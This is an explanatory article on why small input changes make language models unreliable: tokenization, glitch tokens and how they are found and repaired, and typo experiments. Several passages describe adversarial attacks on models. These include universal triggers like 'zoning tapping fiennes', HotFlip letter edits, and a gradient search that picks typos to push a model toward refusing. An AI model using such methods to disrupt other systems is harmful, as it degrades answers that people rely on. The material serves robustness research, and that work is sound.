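# How small input changes, nonsensical tokens and contradictory wording make language models less reliable

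## How a language model reads text and how its robustness is tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting millions or billions of numbers (its parameters) until it gives high probability to the words that come next. They usually then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model is robust if its answers stay correct when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Models often fail at this. A model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the same question contains a typo, a doubled space or an unrelated sentence. It may also answer a question that contradicts itself as if the question made sense. These failures vary a good deal in severity depending on the model, when it was released and how the test is designed.

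### From characters to probabilities

A model usually works on tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens, which may be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes, and gives each one a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 14 tokenizers with vocabularies of 259 to more than 256,000 entries.

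Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build a vocabulary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from data compression for use in translation software. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. The paper's toy dictionary contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. No pair is more frequent than "e" and "s", which appear together nine times, so the first merge creates "es". Later merges create "est", "lo", "low", "ne", "new" and finally "newest" as a single token. (The published version also marks the ends of words, which makes no difference here.) The method is attractive because it can split a word missing from the dictionary, such as "lowest", into sensible pieces, "low" and "est". Swapping two letters of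 "newest" gives "newset". The merges for "es" and "est" no longer apply, so the word becomes four tokens, "new", "s", "e" and "t", instead of one.

Real tokenizers behave the same way. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. One stray letter turns it into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. The same typo can also affect different models differently. In the tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, GPT-4o's tokenizer split "doctro", a misspelling of "doctor", into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's split it into "do", "ct" and "ro". ByT5, which works on bytes, produced the same six units as for "doctor", with the last two swapped.

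*Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025) describes a course that used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Students saw the eleven characters of "What is AI?" split into four tokens (What, is, AI and the question mark). The large version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and holds a list of 1,280 numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The model looks up the four embeddings and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list at every position, mixing in information from earlier positions, so the numbers at "AI" come to depend on "What is" as well. These intermediate lists are called hidden states. From the last hidden state at the final position, the model computes the probability that each of the 50,257 tokens comes next. The software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats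 the calculation. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), an interactive tool for non-experts, displays these stages on a GPT-2 model running in the user's browser.

Everything a model computes from a text depends on the token numbers, and the same spelling can be split into tokens in more than one way. A tokenizer normally produces one particular split, called the canonical tokenization. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which can be the single token 66917 or the sequence 602, 8145, 179086. The two look identical on a screen, but the model receives them as different inputs with different embeddings.

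Word splitting seems to explain some of these failures, but not all of them. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split, and in one example replacing "bury" (which splits into "b" and "ury") with "hide" corrected the answer. But tokenizers tend to split rare words, which may make questions harder anyway. Tsuji and colleagues addressed this with a control set that splits the correctly spelled word into as many pieces as the typo does ("young" becomes "y" and "oung"), which separates the effect of the split from the effect of the wrong letter. Models also fail when no word is split. "Week" and "weak" are both ordinary single tokens, yet putting "weak" into a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 *TokSuite* models fail.

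Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A reasoning model is one trained to produce a long chain of thought by default. The steps become part of the text that the model continues, so an early misreading may carry through to the answer, or a later step may correct it. A perturbation (any change that a researcher makes to an input to see how the output changes) can also do harm when the answer stays right, by making the chain much longer, which takes more time and money.

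### Kinds of perturbation

The IBM Research software library *perturber* (Tran, 2026) groups 68 perturbations into 11 families. A broader grouping, by what each edit changes, is enough to follow the research.

| What changes | Examples | Does the correct answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "noide" for "noise"; a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter | No |
| Tokens | "unbelievable" supplied as three tokens; a random vocabulary entry put in place of a word | Not if the letters stay the same; otherwise it may |
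| Wording | a synonym; "don't" for "do not" | No, provided the new wording fits |
| Layout | a doubled space; a line break in mid-sentence; dashes for numbers in a list | No |
| Added sentences | a remark about a different person or event | No, if the remark is irrelevant |
| Logical content | a missing premise; two premises that conflict | Often; the right response may be to point out the fault |

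Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that a model cannot repeat or interpret properly. They belong with the token-level changes, although the entry itself causes the problem and no normal word has to be edited.

How researchers choose the edit matters just as much. Natural noise consists of errors people have made, which researchers collect from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays. Random edits apply a rule at random, such as replacing one letter in each word with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. In an adversarial search, a program tries many edits and keeps those that do the most damage. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared tokens selected by a search with random tokens substituted at the same positions in ordinary text. The selected tokens disturbed the output more in all six models tested (four sizes of GPT-2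 and two small Qwen2.5 models). A failure rate from an adversarial search therefore doesn't show how often ordinary typing errors will make a model fail.

### Early experiments, 2017 to 2019

Researchers developed most of these methods before today's chatbots, on much smaller systems that were each built for a single task. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took programs that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph and added one sentence to the paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a leading program correctly answered John Elway. When the added sentence mentioned the jersey number of a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program answered Jeff Dean. Across 16 programs, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Later that year, in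 *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested translation systems on misspelled German. One system, Nematus, scored 34.22 on clean text by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, but 10.68 with real human misspellings and 0.61 with one wrong key in every word. The two noisy scores are not quite comparable, because the researchers had real misspellings for only about 40% of the words. A German speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled passage that the systems failed to translate.

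Adversarial search on text developed quickly after that. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used a news classifier's parameters to work out which letter to change. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a "P" changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searched for a single piece of text, a trigger, that would cause errors on any input. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", placed before positive film reviews, cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Triggers found on one model also worked on others. These results are only weak evidence about current models, but later studies have used the same experimental designs.

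### What makes a test fair

The basic test is simple. Researchers take questions with known answers, give a model both the clean and the altered versions, and compare the accuracy. Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop:

(clean accuracy − altered accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% on clean inputs to 60% on altered ones has lost 20 percentage points, or 25% of its clean accuracy. Studies use both figures, so a reported drop could be either one. Both can also hide many changes in individual answers. When Tran swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there" in a set of multiple-choice questions, average accuracy hardly changed for any model, but around fifty answers changed on each, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

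A fall in accuracy counts as a failure of robustness only if the changed question still means the same as before. Small spelling changes usually preserve the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify altered news stories that their classifier had mislabelled, and the workers' median accuracy was 85.71%, compared with 87.49% on the original stories. Added words are more likely to change the meaning. One trigger in the study by Wallace and colleagues was the word "nobody", placed before a sentence that followed from another. Accuracy on such pairs fell from about 90% to below 1%, but "nobody" arguably reverses the meaning, so the models were perhaps not so wrong. The word "championship" lowered accuracy almost as much, and those errors are harder to attribute to a change in meaning.

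Many recent studies use another language model to check whether an edit preserves the input's meaning. Tran used Llama-3.3-70B, which judged the meaning unchanged in every layout edit but in only 74% of word-level edits, on a test set of six input texts. Such judges also make mistakes. This one accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". When an edit is meant to change the logic, as with a contradictory premise, sameness of meaning is the wrong standard, and researchers have to work out again what a correct response would be.

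A robustness test must also score answers correctly. A program that looks for a letter in a fixed place will mark a right answer wrong if the altered prompt makes the model phrase its reply differently. Log-likelihood scoring avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of the answer options and ignoring the written reply, but it has other faults. Scores also depend on how strict the metric is, since F1 gives partial credit for an answer with some of the right words and exact match gives none.

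A model that picks tokens with some randomness can answer the same question differently on two runs, so researchers need to run the clean version repeatedly to measure how much answers vary without any perturbation. Small question sets add further uncertainty. The main part of *TokSuite* uses 40 questions, translated into five languages and altered in many ways. On a single pass through 40 questions, one changed answer shifts accuracy by 2.5 points. Altıntaş and colleagues resampled their results 10,000 times to calculate 95% intervals for their figures. These intervals help prevent readers from making too much of small differences, but resampling doesn't make the set of questions more varied.

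Two choices in test design can make random variation look like damage from a perturbation. The first is counting only the worst of several tries. If a person answers correctly nine times in ten, independently each time, the chance of making no mistakes in five tries is 0.9^5, or 59%, even without a perturbation. Jia and Liang noticed this effect when they tested people, who scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with one added sentence picked at random, and 79.5 when the researchers counted the worst result over up to five added sentences. The second is keeping only questions that the model already answers correctly. Tsuji and colleagues did this deliberately to study how models recover from typos, so accuracy on the clean text was 100% by construction and could only fall. In such a test, a harmless edit that changes borderline answers in both directions would look harmful, because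 the test excludes the wrong answers that the edit might have corrected.

### What each kind of evidence can show

User reports establish that a particular model failed at a particular time, and they have revealed failures that nobody was looking for, but they don't show how common failures are. Testing every token in a model's vocabulary gives the share of tokens that cause failures, but doesn't measure how often users encounter those tokens.

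Controlled experiments give the best evidence that a specific change causes a specific loss. *TokSuite* is a strong example because its 14 models share their architecture, training settings and starting values and draw on the same body of text, so differences between them come from the tokenizer. The average relative drop in performance ranged from 17% with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 27% with Tekken. However, the models have only about a billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. The tokenizers also differ from each other in several ways at once, so the experiment does not show what makes a tokenizer good.

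Automated searches show that damaging inputs exist and roughly how bad they can be, but not how common they are. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because a better search might succeed. Stress tests with heavily scrambled text find the point at which performance collapses, but by then the text may have lost its meaning, in which case the model can't fairly be faulted for failing to answer. Re-tests on newer models show whether a weakness has lasted, but seldom why it has gone, since the published examples may be in the training data.

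Mathematical analysis can cover every input at once, but only for models that satisfy its assumptions. Measuring hidden states reveals effects that are not visible in the output, but it requires an open-weight model, one with published parameters. These measurements are easy to over-interpret. A typo that adds a token shifts everything after it, so a position-by-position comparison ends up comparing unrelated words, as Chan and colleagues caution about their own figures. Even a clear difference in hidden states does not prove that the difference caused the error.

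Tests of remedies come closest to what users want to know, but a remedy may work only for the kind of noise it was designed for. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial misspellings recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to real misspellings. On another translation task, MTNT, the same training made no significant difference.

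## Glitch tokens: reports from users and tests of whole vocabularies

### Reports from users

In early 2023 two researchers grouped the token embeddings of GPT models into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each one. They expected a typical member of the cluster, but the same few odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of the token). When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, responded with evasions, invented spellings and insults, such as "You're a jerk." when asked to repeat "StreamerBot".

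The researchers then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and it failed on a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it still had trouble with 374. The researchers attributed 241 of these to mere confusion, such as completing "ysics" to "physics", and classed the other 133 as truly strange. Several of the 133 are the names of Reddit users who posted, in some cases tens of thousands of times, in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The names probably appeared often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to get their own tokens.

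*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites three later reports about newer models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, as evidence that the problem persists. The reports are rather different from one another.

The GPT-5 case, from September 2025, resembles the original one. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", the model wrote a Malayalam word that means "people". It had evidently learned roughly what the token means but couldn't reproduce it. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's parameters, but publishing those of a related model, gpt-oss, made such tokens easier to find. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss tokenizer as an extension of the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, and GPT-5 has the same basic vocabulary.

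The Opus 5 case doesn't seem to involve a faulty vocabulary entry. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) describes sending the model the words "see the below" with a dash on the next line. Opus 5 replied with long passages that looked like other people's messages. Hruss first suspected a leak of real users' prompts, but later concluded that the model was continuing the message as if the user hadn't finished it. One reader who tried to reproduce the behaviour saw it about 70% of the time. Another never saw it in more than 30 attempts in the chat app, but did see it through the developer interface.

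A post on the personal blog Austin’s Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), reports a similar failure. When the message was only three dashes, the model's replies included short stories, essays and technical specifications. Replies to "---" averaged 1,326 tokens, compared with 96 for "--", which the model correctly said looked like an empty message. The blogger's explanation is that the model treats "---" as the start of a document, because three dashes are a valid mark in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. These averages come from only 72 calls across about fifteen inputs, and ten identical calls with "---" produced anything from 17 to 4,867 tokens, so small differences between the inputs' averages mean little.

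The blog's result on system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message) is better supported. Opus 5 wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls without a system prompt, but in none of 24 calls with a one-line prompt explaining that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface. People who use ordinary chat products will therefore seldom see the failure.

The GPT-6 citation is to a bug report on OpenAI's forum whose title describes an endless loop of repeated tokens. A loop alone is poor evidence of a glitch token. In one run at Austin's Nerdy Things, Opus 5 drafted a suitable reply, then wrote "Done." 27 times, "Final." 23 times and "Answer." 22 times before giving the reply.

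So only the GPT-5 report clearly shows a glitch token in a recent model. Such reports also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT's answer to " Smartstocks" changed from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks, and by 14 February 2023 ChatGPT seemed to handle the original strings normally.

### Why some vocabulary entries fail

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than the model's training data. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token, but if the string is rare or absent in the training data, the model has little chance to learn what that token stands for. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these under-trained tokens.

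Each vocabulary entry starts with an embedding of arbitrary numbers. A training step adjusts only the input embeddings of the tokens in that step's text, except that weight decay, a common setting, shrinks parameters slightly at every step. The embedding of a token absent from the training text therefore drifts towards zero, or stays near its starting value if the developers don't use weight decay. At every step the model also assigns a probability to each entry in the vocabulary, and training lowers the probability of those that did not come next, so a token that never comes next has its probability lowered every time. When a prompt asks the model to repeat such a token, the model receives meaningless numbers as input and has also learned never to write the token.

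Models that share a tokenizer provide a natural experiment. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI that uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, had 178.

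Byte-pair encoding also creates bad entries, because it keeps the intermediate pieces of every merge. GPT-2's vocabulary therefore contains " TheNitrome" as well as " TheNitromeFan", but the tokenizer almost never produces the shorter piece because it merges further whenever "Fan" follows. A single document can also be enough to create an entry. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for programming, published their tokenizer's training data, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one file that repeats dummy Latin text to illustrate long variable names in Java. "Ostschwizertütsch", a word for eastern Swiss German, comes from another file, a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

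### Finding under-trained tokens

The first of three steps in Land and Bartolo's method uses only the tokenizer. They convert each vocabulary entry to text and tokenize that text again. If a different token comes back, no ordinary input can produce the entry, and they call it unreachable. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens. Land and Bartolo set aside unreachable entries and those that hold only part of a character's bytes, since neither kind can go into a written test prompt.

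The second step ranks the remaining entries by how little training they seem to have had. In most models the input embeddings are separate from the numbers that the model uses to compute output probabilities. For these, the indicator is simply the length of the input embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), because neglected embeddings shrink. Some models use one set of numbers for both purposes. There the researchers start from entries that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their embeddings into a reference vector u. They then compute the cosine distance between u and the embedding e of every other token:

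distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (|e| |u|)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Since training pushes all unused tokens in a similar direction, a small distance suggests that a token had little or no training.

In the third step, the researchers test the model's behaviour on the 2% of entries with the most suspicious scores. They build repetitive prompts that would make any normal token a very likely continuation, and confirm a token as under-trained only if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

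OLMo's training data is public, which made it possible to check the whole procedure. The indicators tracked how often each token occurs in the training data across ten orders of magnitude. Running the third step on all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191. Running it on only the 993 most suspicious tokens, about 2% of the total, confirmed 175 (the paper's summary table has 178), or about nine in ten of those found by the full test.

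| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
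| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

The typical share is between 0.1% and 1%. The true figure for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 is probably higher than the one in the table, because about 83% of the candidates on the 2% shortlist failed and some tokens outside it would probably fail too. Google's two Gemma models have the same vocabulary but very different counts, so the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation.

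The method requires access to the model's parameters, so for closed models Land and Bartolo could only ask the model to repeat exactly strings that had failed in open models with the same or a similar tokenizer. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these strings. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with its own problematic tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements. Some suspicious fragments from Claude 2's vocabulary caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to have a different tokenizer.

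A search for short embeddings can also miss suspect tokens. In gpt-oss, about 936 vocabulary entries have very short embeddings, and nearly all of these are reserved markers or bytes that hardly occur in valid text. The tokens for Chinese spam phrases and for some rare Abkhaz and Thai words have unusually long embeddings instead. Some of these tokens probably occurred in training, but too rarely for the model to learn them well.

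### Looser tests and larger counts

Later researchers stopped using a shortlist and tested tokens in more ways. A token now passes only if the model can repeat it, spell it character by character, and count its characters. Li and colleagues added the spelling and counting tests in 2024. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, which words the tests in more varied ways, and GlitchEdit, a repair method.

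In the GlitchPatch paper, Tang and colleagues ran the three tests on every vocabulary entry of ten open-weight models and labelled an entry a glitch token if it failed any of them. By that standard Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451, or 11.86%. Mistral-7B has the highest share, at 19.5%.

These figures are easy to misread. They are on a far looser standard than Land and Bartolo's, since a model can understand a word perfectly well and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues also give the counts under stricter definitions:

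| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

Across all ten models, only 55% of the supposed glitch tokens fail the repetition test. Even that count is much larger than Land and Bartolo's. They confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while the repetition test alone gives about 21 times as many in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Much of the difference must come from the scoring. Land and Bartolo confirmed a token only if the model gave it almost no probability on every one of several prompts. Tang and colleagues counted a token as failing unless the model's reply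 to a single instruction matched it byte for byte. Models often leave off a token's leading space. Land and Bartolo's varied prompts compensate for this, but in the newer test it might be enough to make a token fail. The newer tests also include the partial characters that Land and Bartolo set aside.

The two Llama models in the table have the same vocabulary, yet the larger one fails on 28% fewer entries. So many failures depend on how capable the model is, not just on a defect in the entry. Tang and colleagues defend the counting test by pointing out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, which suggests that the models can count characters in general. That is a fair point, but long strings are harder to count than short ones, so comparing normal and glitch tokens of equal length would be a better check.

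Whether glitch tokens matter in use depends on the task. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked about "fort awesome" describes an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token in that model, it describes a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested them in three tasks. The models gave a relevant answer about a name containing the token 43.7% of the time, copied a sentence containing it exactly 39.5% of the time, and used it correctly as a name in program code 52.6% of the time. About 71% of the tokens led to a failure in at least one task. Some of those failures would probably happen with any rare name, so 71% is an upper limit on the share of tokens that cause failures themselves.

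Glitch tokens rarely affect ordinary test questions. In four standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, arithmetic and programming, only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, even by the loose definition. Across the ten models, GlitchPatch replaced a glitch token in 489 cases, and the replacement changed whether the answer was right in just 7. Someone who works with unusual product names or code identifiers has more reason to worry about glitch tokens than someone asking exam questions.

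### Repairs

Three of the four repair methods that Tang and colleagues compared work inside the model. GlitchEdit changes the embedding of the bad token by mixing it with those of one to ten normal tokens near it. It tries different proportions and keeps a mixture only if the model's behaviour improves. GlitchProber leaves the parameters unchanged. While the model is running, it compares neuron activity in the later layers with statistics from 2,000 reference tokens and corrects values that look abnormal. GlitchCleaner adds an adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters, which switches on when one of the listed tokens appears.

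All three require access to the model's internals, which a company may not want to change once it has tested and deployed the model. The alternative is to change the token numbers the model receives. If the tokenizer supplied "fort" and "awesome" in place of the single bad token, the text would stay the same and the model would receive two embeddings that were properly trained.

The most obvious fix for a glitch token, deleting the merge rule that creates it, made things worse when Tang and colleagues tried it. Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary contains the glitch token "rastructure", which the tokenizer also uses to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the rules fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens and broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens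 are much more numerous, this fixed about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300, and the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. Deleting more rules to split the tokens into smaller pieces broke still more normal tokens and didn't reliably fix more glitch tokens.

GlitchPatch does not change the merge rules. After the ordinary tokenizer runs, the program looks for glitch tokens in the output and replaces their numbers using a prepared table. It leaves "Infrastructure" unchanged because the tokenizer turns the word into one good token, and it replaces "rastructure" only when that string appears as a separate token.

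Preparing the table is the hard part, since a string may have dozens of possible splits. For each glitch token the program lists sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes, and ranks them by how often their parts, and neighbouring pairs of parts, fail some simple tests. It tries the best eight on the model, using 12 test questions on repeating, spelling and counting, and calculates a score for each:

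U = N_fix ÷ m − κ × N_reg ÷ m₊ − λ × Δ ÷ B

Here m is the number of questions (12), N_fix is how many of the original failures the new split corrects, m₊ is how many questions the model passed with the original token, and N_reg is how many of those it fails with the new split. Δ is the number of extra tokens, and B is the maximum allowed (8). The settings κ = 2 and λ = 0.02 penalize new failures heavily and extra length lightly. A split needs a score above 0.05.

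Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 questions with the original token. A split into three tokens that corrects 6 of the 8 failures and causes no new ones scores 6/12 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.495, so it qualifies. If the split also makes the model fail one of the 4 questions it had passed, the score falls by 2 × 1/4 to −0.005 and the program rejects it. Every candidate must also pass three separate checks, and the winner must pass four more questions that were not used to choose it.

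GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average over the ten models, compared with 70.73% for GlitchCleaner, 58.39% for GlitchEdit and 24.63% for GlitchProber. Its average is 82.24% when only repetition failures are counted. Choosing a split for each token separately makes a large difference. Undoing the last merge of each glitch token, without deleting any rules, fixed only 38% to 44% in the three models tested.

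No normal token stopped working, but this follows from the design. The table contains only glitch tokens, so a normal token on its own reaches the model exactly as before. A longer text that contains a glitch token changes, and in the four benchmarks two answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. The questions used to select a split differ from the final test only in wording, so the 85% figure may be too high. The three practical tasks are a harder test, and average accuracy on them rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

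About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no usable alternative, mostly because they are single bytes or very short pieces. The table also works for only one version of one model, so it has to be rebuilt after any further training. Rebuilding it takes 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors.

### Alternative splits of ordinary text

GlitchPatch can work only because models understand splits that their tokenizers never produce. It isn't obvious that they should. A model whose training data always contains "probable" as one token has no direct evidence that "prob" followed by "able" is the same word. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless found in 2025 that models without any special preparation often cope with such splits. (Some developers do prepare a model for them, by splitting its training text at random.)

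Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked at how this ability develops. They used OLMo-2 7B, which has public snapshots from different points in its training. They took programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, split the same text in many different ways, and recorded the hidden state at the last position of the prompt in each layer. Subtracting the hidden state for the canonical tokenization gives the displacement that a split causes:

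displacement = hidden state with the alternative split − hidden state with the canonical one

The average displacement measures whether alternative splits push the model in a common direction, and the variance measures how widely their effects scatter. Both shrank considerably during training but didn't reach zero, so the model was learning to treat different splits of a text as nearly the same. The average displacement grew in the final layer, but that layer only rescales the numbers from the layer before, so the growth needn't mean that the model reverses what earlier layers did. Typos produced a similar pattern in the average displacement.

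The remaining differences are large enough to change answers. Jain and colleagues gave the finished OLMo-2 7B Instruct model several splits of each problem and always took the most probable next token, so only the split could change the answer. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k splits led to a correct answer. Because that measure can only rise with k, the useful comparison is with k ordinary attempts at the canonical split, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Alternative splits did worse than these attempts on some easy problems, but on some others they led to correct programs that the ordinary attempts never found.

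Success with alternative splits and ordinary success both rose gradually while the model was learning from general text, then jumped when the developers trained it on example answers to instructions. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the later training plays a dominant part in making models insensitive to the split. The evidence for this is weaker than for the change in hidden states. A model that gets better at programming will solve more problems under any split it can read, and the researchers say the reason for the parallel improvement is unclear.

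## Controlled experiments with typos and lookalike characters

### How researchers simulate typing errors

A typo usually changes both a word's letters and how the word is split into tokens. Most experiments imitate typing slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key ("expkains" for "explains"), swapping two letters ("meltde" for "melted"), leaving a letter out or adding one. A program inserts the errors at random places, so researchers can control exactly how many a text contains.

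These experiments count errors in different ways. The main test in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered one letter in 10% of the words. *Adding typos made Haiku's accuracy go up*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the human typo rate at about 3%, but seems to count characters rather than words. In its 24-word sample text, a 4% rate damages 3 words and a 16% rate damages half the words. One damaged word in ten is therefore fairly normal for careless typing, while a 16% rate on the post's scale is much worse than most people's typing.

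A single typo can do more damage in Japanese because people usually type the sounds of a word in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" gives 参加, "participation", but "sanak" gives 三亜k, which is meaningless. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) imitated this process by converting words to Roman letters, swapping or replacing letters, and converting the result back. They also tested three milder errors: choosing a wrong word with the right sound ("oxidation" is also pronounced "sanka"), typing an English word with the Japanese editor switched on, and using the wide forms of Latin letters and digits.

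Eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters answered 384 multiple-choice questions with errors only in the question text. Swapped and replaced letters consistently lowered accuracy, while the three milder types of error had little effect. The result for homophone errors is the least certain, because the program could only replace words on a prepared list, and many questions may have contained few or none of these words.

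MulTypo, a typo generator presented at the ACL conference in 2026, extends the approach to many languages by using each language's keyboard layout. Its developers tested 18 open-weight models from three families on five tasks covering inference between sentences, multiple-choice questions, mathematical reasoning and translation. Typos lowered performance across the tasks, with larger losses when a model had to reason or write text than when it only had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models were more robust to typos in languages with plentiful training data. They were also more robust when translating misspelled English into another language than when translating misspelled text from another language into English.

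The MulTypo study also found that instruction tuning, which further trains a model on example answers, improves scores on clean text but can make the model more sensitive to typos. Part of the added sensitivity may arise because a model with a higher clean score has more correct answers that typos can turn wrong.

The gap between languages appears in commercial models too. Okewunmi et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, found that as typos increased, answers got worse gradually for English questions but much faster for Yorùbá ones. At 40% noise, GPT-4o's comprehension in Yorùbá fell by more than half, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined by similar amounts. Few people make that many typos, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

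### Random typos and chosen typos

Typos do much more damage when a program selects them. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, built a search that uses gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the model's output. The program picks one of the most influential words at random, picks a letter in it, and makes one of four errors: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. It generates a batch of these edits and keeps the one with the lowest loss:

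loss = −log p(T | Q)

Q is the edited question and T is the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to give that reply. The program then repeats the process on the edited question until it has made the required number of edits.

The main results are for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Mistral-7B solved 43.7% of them without typos, 38.6% after one chosen edit, 27.1% after four and 19.2% after eight. With four random edits it still solved 39.2%, so choosing the edits made the loss almost four times as large (16.6 points compared with 4.5). Random edits didn't lower Gemma-7B's score (39.9% before and 40.3% after), but four chosen ones cut it to 29.8%.

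Edits chosen for Mistral-7B also affected other models. On samples of 100 problems, eight edits lowered accuracy from 72% to 58% for ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and from 88% to 81% for GPT-4.

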